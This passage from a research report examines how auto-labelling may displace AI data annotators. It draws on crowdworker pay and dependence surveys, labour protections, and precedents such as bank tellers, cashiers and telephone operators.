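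Unpaid time lowers earnings even more in crowdwork. *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018) recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks instead of asking them what they earned. It counted the time they spent searching for tasks and working on tasks that requesters rejected or that they never submitted themselves. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers made more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more work.

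Krista Pawloski, writing for In These Times, cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study with a less extreme finding, that more than half of Mechanical Turk workers earned below the federal minimum wage. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since people who estimate their own hourly pay may not count the time they spend searching for tasks.

Another older baseline is the International Labour Organization's 2018 report, which surveyed 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries. Raymond and colleagues give its average pay as $4.43 an hour, for 18.6 hours a week, and conclude from a comparison with Egypt that hourly rates have been frozen. The figures don't support this, because the Egyptian figure of $1.22 is far below $4.43. They don't show that pay has fallen either, since the older survey covered many other countries. Raymond and colleagues also describe the $4.43 inconsistently, in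 one place as the average for the whole survey and in another as the average for developing countries.

Where annotators live affects what they earn for the same work. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva) reports that a worldwide survey of crowdworkers by the research project Fairwork found substantially worse conditions in the Global South, even when workers had the same client, did the same tasks and performed at least as well. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that Spanish recordings made in Spain can pay over three times as much as those made in Latin America.

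Companies and workers often disagree about whether pay reaches the legal minimum. Silva cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipino workers labelling data for self-driving vehicles through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum. Scale AI told Silva's organisation, the research group SOMO, that its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Both could be true if the company counts only time spent on tasks and the workers also count time spent waiting for work, but neither side's figures are detailed enough to check.

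### How much people depend on the money

In Egypt, three-quarters of respondents said they depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills, and 83% gave financial necessity as their main reason for doing the work. Yet nearly half had another job, and almost two-thirds of those jobs were full-time. Both can be true because many of the households are poor, with about 47% having less than 8,000 Egyptian pounds ($169) a month from all sources. For a household with exactly 8,000 pounds, the average platform income of 2,793 pounds would be 35% of the total. Few respondents had spent their latest platform earnings on things like hobbies or holidays.

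The 2018 International Labour Organization survey found that platforms were the primary source of income for 32% of crowdworkers. That figure leaves out people who earn more from another job but need both incomes, so having a second job doesn't show that someone can easily do without annotation.

The American workers earned far more than the Egyptians, but 86% of the 160 surveyed worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The survey may overstate these problems, because dissatisfied workers are probably more likely to answer a union's questions.

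Evidence from Latin America is thinner. Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. About 71% said they had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Respondents passed the questionnaire on to people they knew. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation firm. Some respondents must have skipped the question about jobs, because the exact figure, 71.4%, isn't possible with 30 answers. The results are a sign that irregular pay and multiple jobs are common, but they shouldn't be treated as estimates for the region.

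| Source | Place and date | Sample | Hourly pay | Hours a week | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 75 countries, 2018 | 3,500 | $4.43 (average) | 18.6 | Primary income for 32% |
| Raymond and colleagues | Egypt, 2024 | 639 | $1.22 (average) | 12.3 | 75% need it to pay bills |
| Communications Workers of America | United States, 2025 | 160 | $15 (median) | 29 paid | 25% rely on public assistance |
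| Mushro | Four Latin American countries, 2025 | 30 | – | – | 71% have two or more jobs |

Many annotators are poorly paid despite being well educated. In Egypt, 60% of respondents had a bachelor of science or another technical degree, and 57% of crowdworkers in the international survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that labellers' wages were low for their level of education, according to Dawn. Some Egyptian workers thought that hiding their degrees would help them get tasks. One asked a focus group, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

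Around 2010, Ross, Irani and Silberman found that Mechanical Turk's workforce was shifting from mostly moderate-income Americans towards a more international group that included many young, well-educated Indians. They suggested that some of these workers might be treating the platform as a full-time job to make ends meet.

### Why the same lost task costs people different amounts

When annotators lose an hour of work, they lose what it paid minus what they can earn in that hour some other way. An Egyptian crowdworker who replaces an hour at $1.22 with one at the national average of $1.01 loses 17% of the pay, while one who finds no other work loses all of it. How badly someone will be hurt therefore depends much more on the availability of other work than on the hourly rate.

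Annotators who also have a salaried job would lose only part of their income if the tasks disappeared. Someone in Egypt who earns the average monthly wage of $195 and another $59 from platforms would lose 23%. That could mean missing a rent payment, but they may be able to work more hours at their other job. In the Egyptian survey, 21% of women had no other job, compared with 10% of men, so women would be more likely to lose everything they earned.

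Carers and disabled people may have few alternatives even where there are plenty of jobs. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time Mechanical Turk worker, describes starting in 2015 after a serious illness made it necessary to work from home. Kauffman recalls that Amazon and its supporters said the platform was never meant to provide a full-time job, and that others suggested workers were choosing to accept low pay. Kauffman says there was "no meaningful choice".

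Pawloski's route was similar. She started using Mechanical Turk in 2008 to earn extra money during maternity leave, and it later became her full-time job. According to MozFest's biography, *Krista M Pawloski* (2023), she had spent most of her adult life in the printing industry before her child's special needs required her to work from home. Even a well-paid job at a nearby print shop might therefore not have helped her. Freelance writing and data entry, the usual remote alternatives, also seem to have shrunk since ChatGPT's release, so a carer could lose both annotation work and its obvious replacement to the same technology.

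For others, the problem is a lack of local jobs. Sherry Stanley, an organiser whose account appears in Irani's *Turkopticon* (2025), lived in rural West Virginia during the decline of coal mining and had no transport. When she was stuck at home and couldn't pay her bills, a friend suggested Mechanical Turk. According to The Atlantic (2018), Pew found in 2016 that a quarter of people using online job platforms did so because there was no other work locally. That figure covers much more than annotation, but it suggests Stanley's situation wasn't rare.

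The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine* describes how Stephanie Costello discovered Mechanical Turk in 2007, while she had a dull office job with a lot of downtime. She lost that job at the start of the 2008 recession and began crowdwork full-time, according to the extract in P2P Foundation's *Mechanical Turk*. She was 50 and had an associate's degree in nursing, but couldn't find suitable work as a nurse. People in her position turn to annotation after failing to find other work, so it is especially optimistic to assume that they will find another job if they are displaced.

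Full-time annotators in poorer countries can face several of these problems together. Mushro describes María, a 34-year-old mother in Caracas, who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because the tasks may be gone if she is 15 minutes late. She checks for more during the day while looking after her child and her elderly mother. Another Venezuelan, Oskarina Fuentes, told AFP that she worked for five platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia, earning between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Using five platforms protects her if one closes or suspends her account, but much less if auto-labelling reduces the supply of tasks on all five at once.

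### What protects annotators when work stops

Employees who lose their jobs may be entitled to notice, redundancy pay and unemployment benefits. Even the legal minimum that Covalen offered its Irish staff was more than most crowdworkers can expect, because platforms usually classify them as independent contractors. Amazon's terms classified Mechanical Turk workers this way, and Irani explains that US law gives independent contractors no right to a minimum wage. Regular US unemployment insurance generally excludes them too. Congress extended benefits to self-employed people during the COVID-19 pandemic, so covering contractors is possible, but the scheme ended in 2021.

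Amazon's bulk email to Mechanical Turk workers arrived on 27 August, 34 days before the platform closed. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of workers saw Amazon's banner about the closure, and that many heard the news from other workers. Amazon's notice directed workers to an FAQ page and offered no compensation.

A contractor can also lose most of their work while the platform stays open. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject finished tasks, keep the results and pay nothing. Each rejection lowered the worker's approval rating, and many requesters hid their tasks from workers whose ratings were too low. If one requester rejected 80 tasks from a newcomer with 500 accepted tasks, the newcomer's rating would fall from 100% to 86%. Jobs like the one Gilardi and colleagues posted required a rating above 90%. The same 80 rejections would leave someone with 100,000 accepted tasks at 99.9%.

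In 2022, a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Irani reports that Amazon later admitted the rejections were a mistake but refused to compensate workers. The unpaid wages totaled only about $700, so workers probably lost much more from the damage to their ratings.

Having an employer doesn't guarantee much protection. Only 23% of the American data workers surveyed had health insurance through their employer. The Filipino workers in the investigation Silva cites reported having no health insurance or paid leave. Silva also found that Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 companies supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. All four scored below five out of ten. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen responded that it had since introduced rates that ensure the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

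National laws often overlook platform annotation. Kenya has no law that specifically regulates annotation, according to Dawn, although ordinary employment law covers staff at outsourcing firms. Egypt's 2025 labour law creates a fund for "non-regular" workers but doesn't explicitly recognise platform work. Raymond and colleagues conclude that the law leaves platform workers without a guaranteed minimum wage or a way to resolve disputes. In their survey, 59% had some health insurance, though many probably got it through another job or a relative. Mushro notes that annotators in India have some access to maternity benefits, social pensions and housing subsidies. These help poor households but aren't designed to replace earnings when tasks run out.

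The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law. The directive requires them to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disputes this must prove that the person is self-employed. Annotators who gain employee status would get the same notice, redundancy and unemployment rights as other employees in their country. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of anyone working through a platform, including the self-employed.

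Courts have had almost no time to decide how the new national laws apply to annotators. Crowdworkers may find it hard to show that a platform controls them, because they choose their own tasks and hours. Irani points out that under American law, Mechanical Turk workers have a more complicated case than Uber drivers because they work for many requesters. Even employee status wouldn't oblige a platform to keep supplying tasks that a model can do. The directive also covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect annotators in Nairobi or Caracas. Silva reported in 2026 that the International Labour Organization was developing a binding standard for platform work, which could cover more of these workers, but it would bind only the countries that ratify it.

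Higher pay doesn't make the work more secure either. American workers on a Google project at Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended the contract and said it would move the work to new suppliers to improve efficiency. The rise may have had nothing to do with that decision.

### What former annotators do next

Researchers know very little about what happens to annotators who leave. After Google ended its contract, Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, but Silva could find no figure for the contractors who lost work. The surveys can't fill this gap. Raymond and colleagues recruited people through tasks on the platforms, so anyone who had stopped logging in would have missed the questionnaire. They also surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't compare the same person's income before and after losing work.

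Most of the Egyptian respondents had been using their platforms for less than seven months. This could mean that many people leave quickly, or that many had recently joined. If people leave because they find better jobs, surveys of those who stay exaggerate how much annotators depend on the work. If they leave because the platform suspended them or the tasks ran out, the surveys miss some of the people who were hurt most. Without interviews with people who have left, it's hard to tell which bias is larger.

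The individual accounts come from unusual people. Pawloski and Kauffman both became organisers at Turkopticon, and Kauffman also became a researcher, but there are very few jobs like these. Pawloski writes that dozens of workers contacted her when Mechanical Turk's closure was announced, but she doesn't say what they did afterwards. She reports that data workers had been moving to competing platforms for years, so this may be the most common next step. It would count as personal recovery only if they earned as much as before.

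Expert annotation would be a much better outcome. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and Dawn found Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier advertising $30 to $50 an hour. At $30 an hour, an Egyptian crowdworker could earn the average monthly platform income in two hours.

No survey has measured how many routine annotators make this move, but the Egyptian data give a rough idea of how many might qualify. About 70% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, but only 81 of 666 (12%) had another job that employers would usually consider highly skilled. Companies hiring experts often want professional experience, so the share with a realistic chance may be closer to 12% than 70%. Some others could qualify through their languages, since Outlier also advertises for experts in Malay. However, Mushro argues that platforms reserve many of the better tasks for people with credentials or corporate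 connections, which leaves most women in lower-paid work.

Openings are also limited. Even if all 30,000 people who work through Mercor each week were former routine annotators, they would be only 5% of the rough minimum of 600,000 annotators worldwide. Other companies hire experts too, but former crowdworkers have to compete for those jobs with laid-off lawyers, writers and tutors.

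## Case histories: cash machines and bank tellers, self-checkout and cashiers

Auto-labelling is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run effect on annotators, but cash machines (ATMs) and self-checkout show what happened to two large occupations, bank tellers and cashiers, after machines took over one of their main tasks. People still cite the cash machine in discussions of AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary published in Fortune in August, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". Both occupations kept their size for decades but are now shrinking in the United States, where the number of bank tellers has fallen by more than 40% since 2007.

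### How teller jobs survived cash machines

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine at a branch on Long Island in 1969. There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by the mid-2010s, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. They dispensed cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

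*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives two reasons why teller employment did not fall as cash machines spread. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run by cutting the average number of tellers at an urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, so banks competing for market share opened more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Second, tellers' remaining work became more valuable to the banks, because tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products.

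On Bessen's figures, new branches in cities made up for most of the teller jobs lost to smaller branch staffs. A city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers each by 2004, or 1,859 tellers, a fall of 7%. Any growth in the national total over those years therefore probably came from elsewhere.

It isn't clear how many of the new branches opened because of cash machines. Conversable Economist adds that many states relaxed their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s, so banks might have opened many of the new ones anyway. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) also mentions deregulation, as a partial cause of the surge in total bank employment up to the early 1980s.

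The estimated effect of the machines depends heavily on how many of the new branches deregulation explains. If it explains all of them, then without cash machines the city would have had 143 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,860 tellers, and the machines eliminated 35% of those jobs. If the machines explain all the new branches, they eliminated only 7%. If each explains half, the loss is about 24%. The machines and the new rules spread over the same decades, so national totals can't separate their effects, but comparing states that changed their rules at different times might.

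Bessen's other reason, that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable, is hard to see in their pay. Their mean hourly pay rose from $9.97 in 2002 to $11.36 in 2007, about as much as consumer prices. Tellers later gained on other workers, as their median pay rose from 78% of the median for all occupations in 2020 to 84% in 2025. But the number of tellers was falling by then, so fewer people benefited. This fits the pattern Gans describes, in which automating the easy tasks raises pay and reduces employment, although many other low-paid Americans also got large pay rises after the pandemic.

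### The fall since 2007

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers counted 526,750 tellers in 2002 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*) and 607,960 in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*). The number fell to 544,150 in May 2011 and 340,820 in May 2023, 44% below the 2007 figure. *Tellers*, an entry in the bureau's careers handbook, puts the number at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035.

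Much of the optimism about tellers dates from before most of this decline. In 2016, Bessen reported that full-time-equivalent teller jobs had grown by 2% a year since 2000. That figure came from household surveys and counted hours. The employer survey, which counts jobs, shows growth of only about 0.4% a year between 2002 and 2011. In October 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still gave the optimistic account, although the Bureau projected a 12% fall in teller jobs from 2018 to 2028.

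In June 2011, President Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses becoming more efficient "with a lot fewer workers". Conversable Economist contrasted this with Bessen's figures, which showed no loss of teller jobs as the machines spread. Teller jobs had fallen by about 10% in four years by the time he spoke, but cash machines were probably not the cause.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the later fall to mobile banking. Cash machines do part of a branch's work, which makes branches cheaper, so banks may open more of them. Phones let customers pay bills and deposit cheques at home, so they need branches less. Cheaper branches can't create many teller jobs once customers stop visiting them. The Bureau gives a similar explanation and also expects further automation inside branches, such as video kiosks that let a teller in one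 location serve customers at several branches.

The timing mostly supports this explanation. Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, but most Americans didn't own a smartphone even in 2011. The loss of 64,000 teller jobs between 2007 and 2011 was therefore probably due more to the financial crisis. The loss of another 203,000 by 2023 fits the spread of mobile banking much better. Bank mergers could also have closed some branches, and nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed.

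Someone who became a teller at 22 in 1969 would have been 60 in 2007, when the employer survey counted 607,960 tellers. The reassuring story about cash machines was more or less right for that person. But the occupation lost nearly half its jobs over the next 16 years, when a teller who started at 22 in 2007 would still have been under 40.

Teller jobs fell by an average of 3.6% a year between 2007 and 2023, but banks may have forced out fewer tellers than the number of jobs they cut. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year, equal to 8% of current jobs, because people retire or move to other occupations. If tellers left at a similar rate between 2007 and 2023, banks could have made many of the cuts by not replacing them. The job counts don't show how often banks did this, or what happened to tellers whose branches closed.

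### Cashiers

Before self-checkout spread, barcode scanners had already cut checkout times by 18% to 19%, according to research that Bessen cites. But the number of cashiers grew after shops widely adopted scanners in the 1980s.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.34 million cashiers in its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and 3.55 million in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*. Its count fell to 3.31 million in May 2011, after the recession, but was back up to 3.54 million in May 2016. Self-checkout was common by then or soon afterwards. According to an industry figure from December 2019, 47% of American consumers used it regularly.

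The decline in cashier jobs came later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* puts the total at 3.11 million in 2025 and projects 2.91 million in 2035, citing self-checkout and online shopping. Together with the teller counts, these figures show how much conclusions about automation's effect on jobs depend on the year the comparison ends.

| End of comparison | Tellers, change since 2002 | Cashiers, change since 2000 |
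|---|---|---|
| 2007 (tellers) or 2008 (cashiers) | +15% | +6% |
| 2011 | +3% | −1% |
| 2016 | – | +6% |
| 2023 | −35% | – |
| 2025 | −36% | −7% |
| 2035 (projected) | −44% | −13% |

The 2025 and 2035 figures come from a slightly broader series that includes self-employed people, so the fall in cashier jobs may be a little larger than the table shows.

In 2011, there were fewer tellers and fewer cashiers than before the recession. Cashier jobs had recovered by 2016, while teller jobs went on to fall much further. Someone looking only at the job counts in 2011 couldn't have known which decline was temporary. Annotators who have lost work since 2022 now face much the same uncertainty about whether it will return.

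Cashier jobs have recently declined faster than officially projected. In an article on occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.60 million cashiers in 2019 and projected a fall of 7.4% by 2029. By 2025 cashier employment had fallen by 14%. The projection didn't account for the pandemic, which disrupted shops and moved some spending online, so the faster decline doesn't measure the effect of self-checkout.

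Studies of individual shops can come closer to measuring that effect. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, compared three stores of a Korean office-supplies chain that adopted self-checkout with 17 that didn't, using daily records from January 2021 to May 2023. Transactions at staffed tills fell by about 16% relative to the other stores, and the average value of those transactions rose by 7%, probably because customers with a few cheap items used the machines. The number of cashiers fell by about 4%.

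The paper describes staffing as stable in one passage and reports a significant fall in another. Stores in the study averaged 2.6 cashiers a day, so a 4% cut means one fewer cashier on about one day in ten. The researchers counted the people who used a staffed till each day, so they would have missed any cut in the length of shifts. A small shop also can't easily cut staff in proportion to transactions, since it may need someone at the till whenever it is open. The effect could therefore be larger in supermarkets with twenty tills, but a sample with only three adopting stores is too small to show whether it is.

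Self-checkout is unlikely to create many cashier jobs through extra demand. If checkout labour makes up 4% of grocery prices and self-checkout removes a quarter of that labour at no cost, a shop that passes on the whole saving can cut prices by 1%. Even if sales then rise by 2%, the shop needs 23.5% less checkout labour than before. Tellers probably made up a much larger share of the cost of a bank branch, so cutting the number of tellers per branch gave banks a stronger reason to open more branches.

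### When customers do the work

Shoppers at a self-checkout scan and bag their own goods, so a person still does much of the cashier's work. Bessen distinguishes this kind of change from automation, using the example of airport kiosks that transfer work from ticket agents to travellers. Automation reduces the labour a task needs, whereas self-service shifts that labour to the customer and may even increase it. Self-checkout seems to increase it. IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and neo-Luddism* cites a study by Lusher, Schnorr and Taylor which found that each item takes longer than it does with a cashier. Customers may still save time if the queue is shorter.

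Bessen sees no particular reason to expect such shifts to cause major job losses overall. But a worker loses pay whether the work goes to a machine or to an unpaid customer. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, for example, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) studied the spread of self-service petrol pumps in the United States between 1977 and 1992. They found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than otherwise similar stations.

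They also point out that shifting work to customers makes productivity growth look better than it is. Suppose a station with four attendants sells 4,000 gallons a day, then switches to self-service and sells the same amount with three. Sales per attendant rise by 33%, from 1,000 to 1,333 gallons, but drivers now do the fourth attendant's work without pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine that replaces workers without much gain in productivity a "so-so technology". *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) applies the term to self-checkout, arguing that it still relies on staff to step in when something goes wrong. Some customers also resent self-checkout. In Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, a cashier recalls a man who asked for the staff discount because he had rung up his own shopping.

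Staff who remain do somewhat different work. Andrews interviewed store managers and union officials in the American grocery industry and found that self-checkout reduced routine scanning but gave cashiers more supervising to do. The overall effect on their skills was mixed.

Some retailers have cut back on self-checkout. In March 2024, Target announced that it would limit self-checkout to ten items in most of its stores and open more staffed lanes (Shift Project, 2024). Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of stores that year, largely because of theft. So companies will go back to paying people if the machines cost them enough. Annotators could benefit in the same way if poor labels damaged AI products, but a shop can find missing goods by counting its stock, while a requester may not notice bad labels without paying someone to check them.

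The closest parallel to self-checkout in annotation is asking users for labels. Chatbot companies already ask users to rate answers as good or bad. If companies replaced enough paid ratings with these, annotators would lose work even if auto-labelling did not improve. Users don't follow written guidelines and may rate an answer highly because it flatters them, so their ratings are probably more useful for general preferences than for specialised judgements.

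### Are tellers and cashiers typical?

Lift operators offer a more alarming precedent. Inventors had produced an automatic lift by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to become comfortable riding without an operator, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Once passengers were willing to press the buttons, operators had no other major task. Demand for lifts grew as cities built more and taller buildings, but this created no work for operators because a machine could do their entire job.

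Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 271 occupations to disappear mainly through automation. Fox News reports that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete, for a total of 38, or 14%. The cause matters for understanding automation, but counting only the automated occupation leaves out other people who lost their jobs, including Bessen's examples of boarding-house keepers and telegraph operators.

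The count also includes only occupations that disappeared completely, so it leaves out telephone operators despite the huge fall in their numbers. Census occupations are broad, so a narrow job such as drawing boxes around pedestrians could vanish while the category containing it remained.

A fairer test would look at every occupation. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article on vulnerable occupations came close, following 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. About 15% of them, which accounted for 9% of jobs in 1999, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Teller jobs have fallen by about 30% per decade since 2007, a faster decline than in most occupations, even though tellers are a famous example of an occupation surviving automation.

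Steep declines were more common among small occupations, affecting 13% of jobs in occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, compared with 5% in those with more than 250,000. Tellers and cashiers are both in the larger group. Annotation is harder to classify by size, because roughly 200,000 Americans earned something from it in 2024 but few had full-time jobs. It probably had a somewhat higher risk of steep decline than teller or cashier work, even before considering what models can do.

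Pessimists have chosen misleading examples too. The Bureau also looked at 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as warnings. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment overall. Customer service representatives gained 32%, while telemarketers lost 51%, which the Bureau attributed mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID. These changes came before ChatGPT, so the historical rates may be too optimistic for work that language models do well.

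### How annotation compares

The case for applying either precedent to annotators depends on how similar their situations are. Five differences matter most.

Cash machines reduced the tellers needed in an average urban branch by 35% over 16 years, and self-checkout took about 16% of transactions away from staffed tills in the Korean stores. Current models can take over a larger share of routine labelling, roughly 54% in the earlier example with two models and nearly all of it if the requester accepts one model's labels unchecked. Annotators who also handle difficult cases, write guidelines and check models do a wider range of work, so they are more like tellers than lift operators.

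Demand for annotation has more room to grow than demand for groceries or bank branches, because shoppers can eat only so much and a city needs only so many branches, while developers may keep finding new things to label. If they do, annotation could gain jobs even as models take over much of the work, as weaving did during mechanization for most of the nineteenth century.

Mobile banking reduced the need for the branches that had kept tellers employed. Annotators could lose work in a similar way if AI developers can train models without buying more labels, as automatic tests already let them do in coding. Tellers had almost forty years between the first cash machine and the first iPhone, but annotators face cheaper labelling and a shrinking need for some kinds of labels at the same time.

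The third difference is who does the remaining work. A teller who handled less cash could learn to recommend savings accounts in the same job, and the Bureau says new tellers need only short training. Cashiers can also supervise self-checkout machines or collect online orders. Employers had some reason to retrain tellers and cashiers, who already knew the customers or the shop. Some annotators similarly move from drawing boxes to correcting a model's boxes. But the growth in annotation is in expert work, often at different companies, and a requester that buys tasks one at a time has little reason to retrain the people who used to do them.

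Location protected tellers and cashiers from competition with lower-paid workers abroad. A bank that opened a branch in Ohio, for example, had to hire people who could get there. Tellers are starting to lose some of this protection as video kiosks let them serve distant branches. A requester, by contrast, can send a labelling project to almost any country. This helps annotators in towns with few employers, who can work for a company thousands of miles away, but annotators in any one place may gain nothing when total demand rises, because the new work can go elsewhere.

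Finally, annotators have less time to adjust because the change is faster. Banks took 21 years to install the first 100,000 cash machines, and had to buy, deliver and maintain each one. A requester can replace one model with a better one by changing a few lines of software. Even during the steep decline in teller jobs, the losses were gradual enough that ordinary departures could absorb much of them. Covalen, whatever the reason, put more than a third of its Dublin staff at risk of losing their jobs in a single announcement, and far too few people leave voluntarily in a few weeks to absorb a cut of that size.

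Distrust could slow the adoption of auto-labelling, as it did with automatic lifts, but adoption is unlikely to take fifty years this time. Millions of passengers had to get used to riding alone, while much of the world's annotation is bought by a few AI companies that build the models themselves.

The teller precedent suggests that the number of annotation jobs could hold steady or even grow while automation is partial and demand is rising. It gives much less reason to expect the same annotators to keep their work, because they lack the protection from distant competitors and the opportunities to move into new tasks that tellers had. The cashier precedent supports the narrower hope that companies will keep or rehire people where machines make expensive mistakes. It also suggests that employment can hold up for years and then fall faster than official forecasters expect.

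Neither tellers nor cashiers lost many of their jobs to automation and then regained them. Teller jobs grew while cash machines spread, then fell after 2007 and have not recovered. Cashier jobs fell and recovered between 2008 and 2016, but the cause was a recession. Total bank employment also fell in the 1990s and later recovered, but Bessen links that fall to the savings and loan crisis. People who argue that annotation jobs will recover after models take over much of the work need an example from another occupation.

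## Following displaced workers: what happened to people whose jobs were automated

A few studies have followed individual workers through automation and compared them with similar people whose jobs it didn't affect. They show what happened to people who left their jobs, which job counts for tellers and cashiers can't. Workers already in the automated job usually lost income, even where total employment didn't fall. Average losses were mostly modest, but some groups lost much more.

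### When the job disappears overnight

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies (mainly AT&T) introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches at exchanges serving over half the country. Each exchange changed over in a few minutes, and in a typical smaller city, the number of young women working as operators then fell by 50% to 80%.

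Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced about 27,000 telephone operators in smaller cities across the ten years between censuses. Women of that period are hard to trace because most changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had linked to census records. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial during the decade with operators in cities that didn't. In case the cities differed in other ways, they also compared operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

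Many telephone operators would have left the job even without dial service. In cities that did not have it, only about a quarter were still operators ten years later, and dial service lowered that share to about a sixth of operators. Operators aged 26 or over were the most likely to stay if they could, and dial service hurt them the most. It made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

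Former operators who were still working tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. These figures are only a rough guide to earnings, because the census didn't collect wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the median 1940 pay for her occupation, so a former operator who became an unusually badly paid shop assistant would appear to earn more than she did.

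Censuses taken ten years apart also miss what happened in between. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities in the early 1930s. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and the other 27 presumably had no job. Many of the women who found work had first been unemployed and ended up with lower wages.

### When an employer automates

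Automation inside a firm is usually less abrupt. *What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) found that Dutch workers lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings over the five years starting when their employer automated. A 2020 draft of the paper put the loss at 10%, or about €4,000.

The Dutch statistics office asks firms how much they spend on outside automation services, which include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers had this data for 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. They counted a firm as automating when the share of its costs spent on these services jumped to at least three times its usual level, and 10,422 firms met this definition.

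They then followed people who had worked at an automating firm for at least three years. They compared these people with workers on similar earnings in the same sector whose firms would also automate, but at least five years later. Workers at firms that never automated would have been a worse comparison, because automating firms tend to be growing faster.

In the draft's estimates, workers lost about 1% of their annual earnings in the year of automation, and the annual loss grew steadily to 3% in the fifth year. The study ends in that year, so it offers no evidence of recovery. By then, workers at automating firms were leaving at a rate of 12.5% a year, versus 8.8% in the comparison group.

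Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the lost income to time out of work, since they found no clear fall in daily pay among people who had jobs. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without work than the comparison group, which spent 82. But 13 days is less than 4% of a year, which seems too little to explain a 10% loss. Pay cuts too small for the study to detect may account for some of the rest.

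The average also combines people who lost their jobs with many who lost nothing. If the whole 9% loss had fallen on one worker in ten, each of them would have lost 90% of a year's pay. The losses were probably spread more widely than that, but the workers hit hardest still lost far more than the average.

Losses were larger for older workers, workers with a middle level of education and those at smaller firms. The 2019 version of the study, *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues), also found that people who had been at the firm longer lost more. The researchers found no such losses when firms invested in computers.

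These estimates apply to people with secure jobs. For almost the whole period, Dutch law limited temporary contracts to three years, so nearly everyone in the sample probably had a permanent contract. Letting a temporary contract lapse costs a firm less than dismissing permanent staff, so temporary workers may have lost their jobs sooner when firms automated. The estimates don't cover those workers.

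### Losses over a career

Five years may be too short to see whether people recover, but Swedish records cover 28 years. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, used them to follow about 877,000 people who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985. Some worked in occupations that later shrank, such as typist, machine fitter and office telephone operator. The researchers identified the declining occupations mainly from American data, counting those whose US employment fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016. These occupations generally shrank in Sweden too.

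Between 1986 and 2013, people in declining occupations earned about 5% less than people in other occupations who had been similar in age, sex, education, earnings and location in 1985. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned only about 2% less. Edin and colleagues consider 2% to 5% an upper limit, because part of the gap may come from gains in growing occupations.

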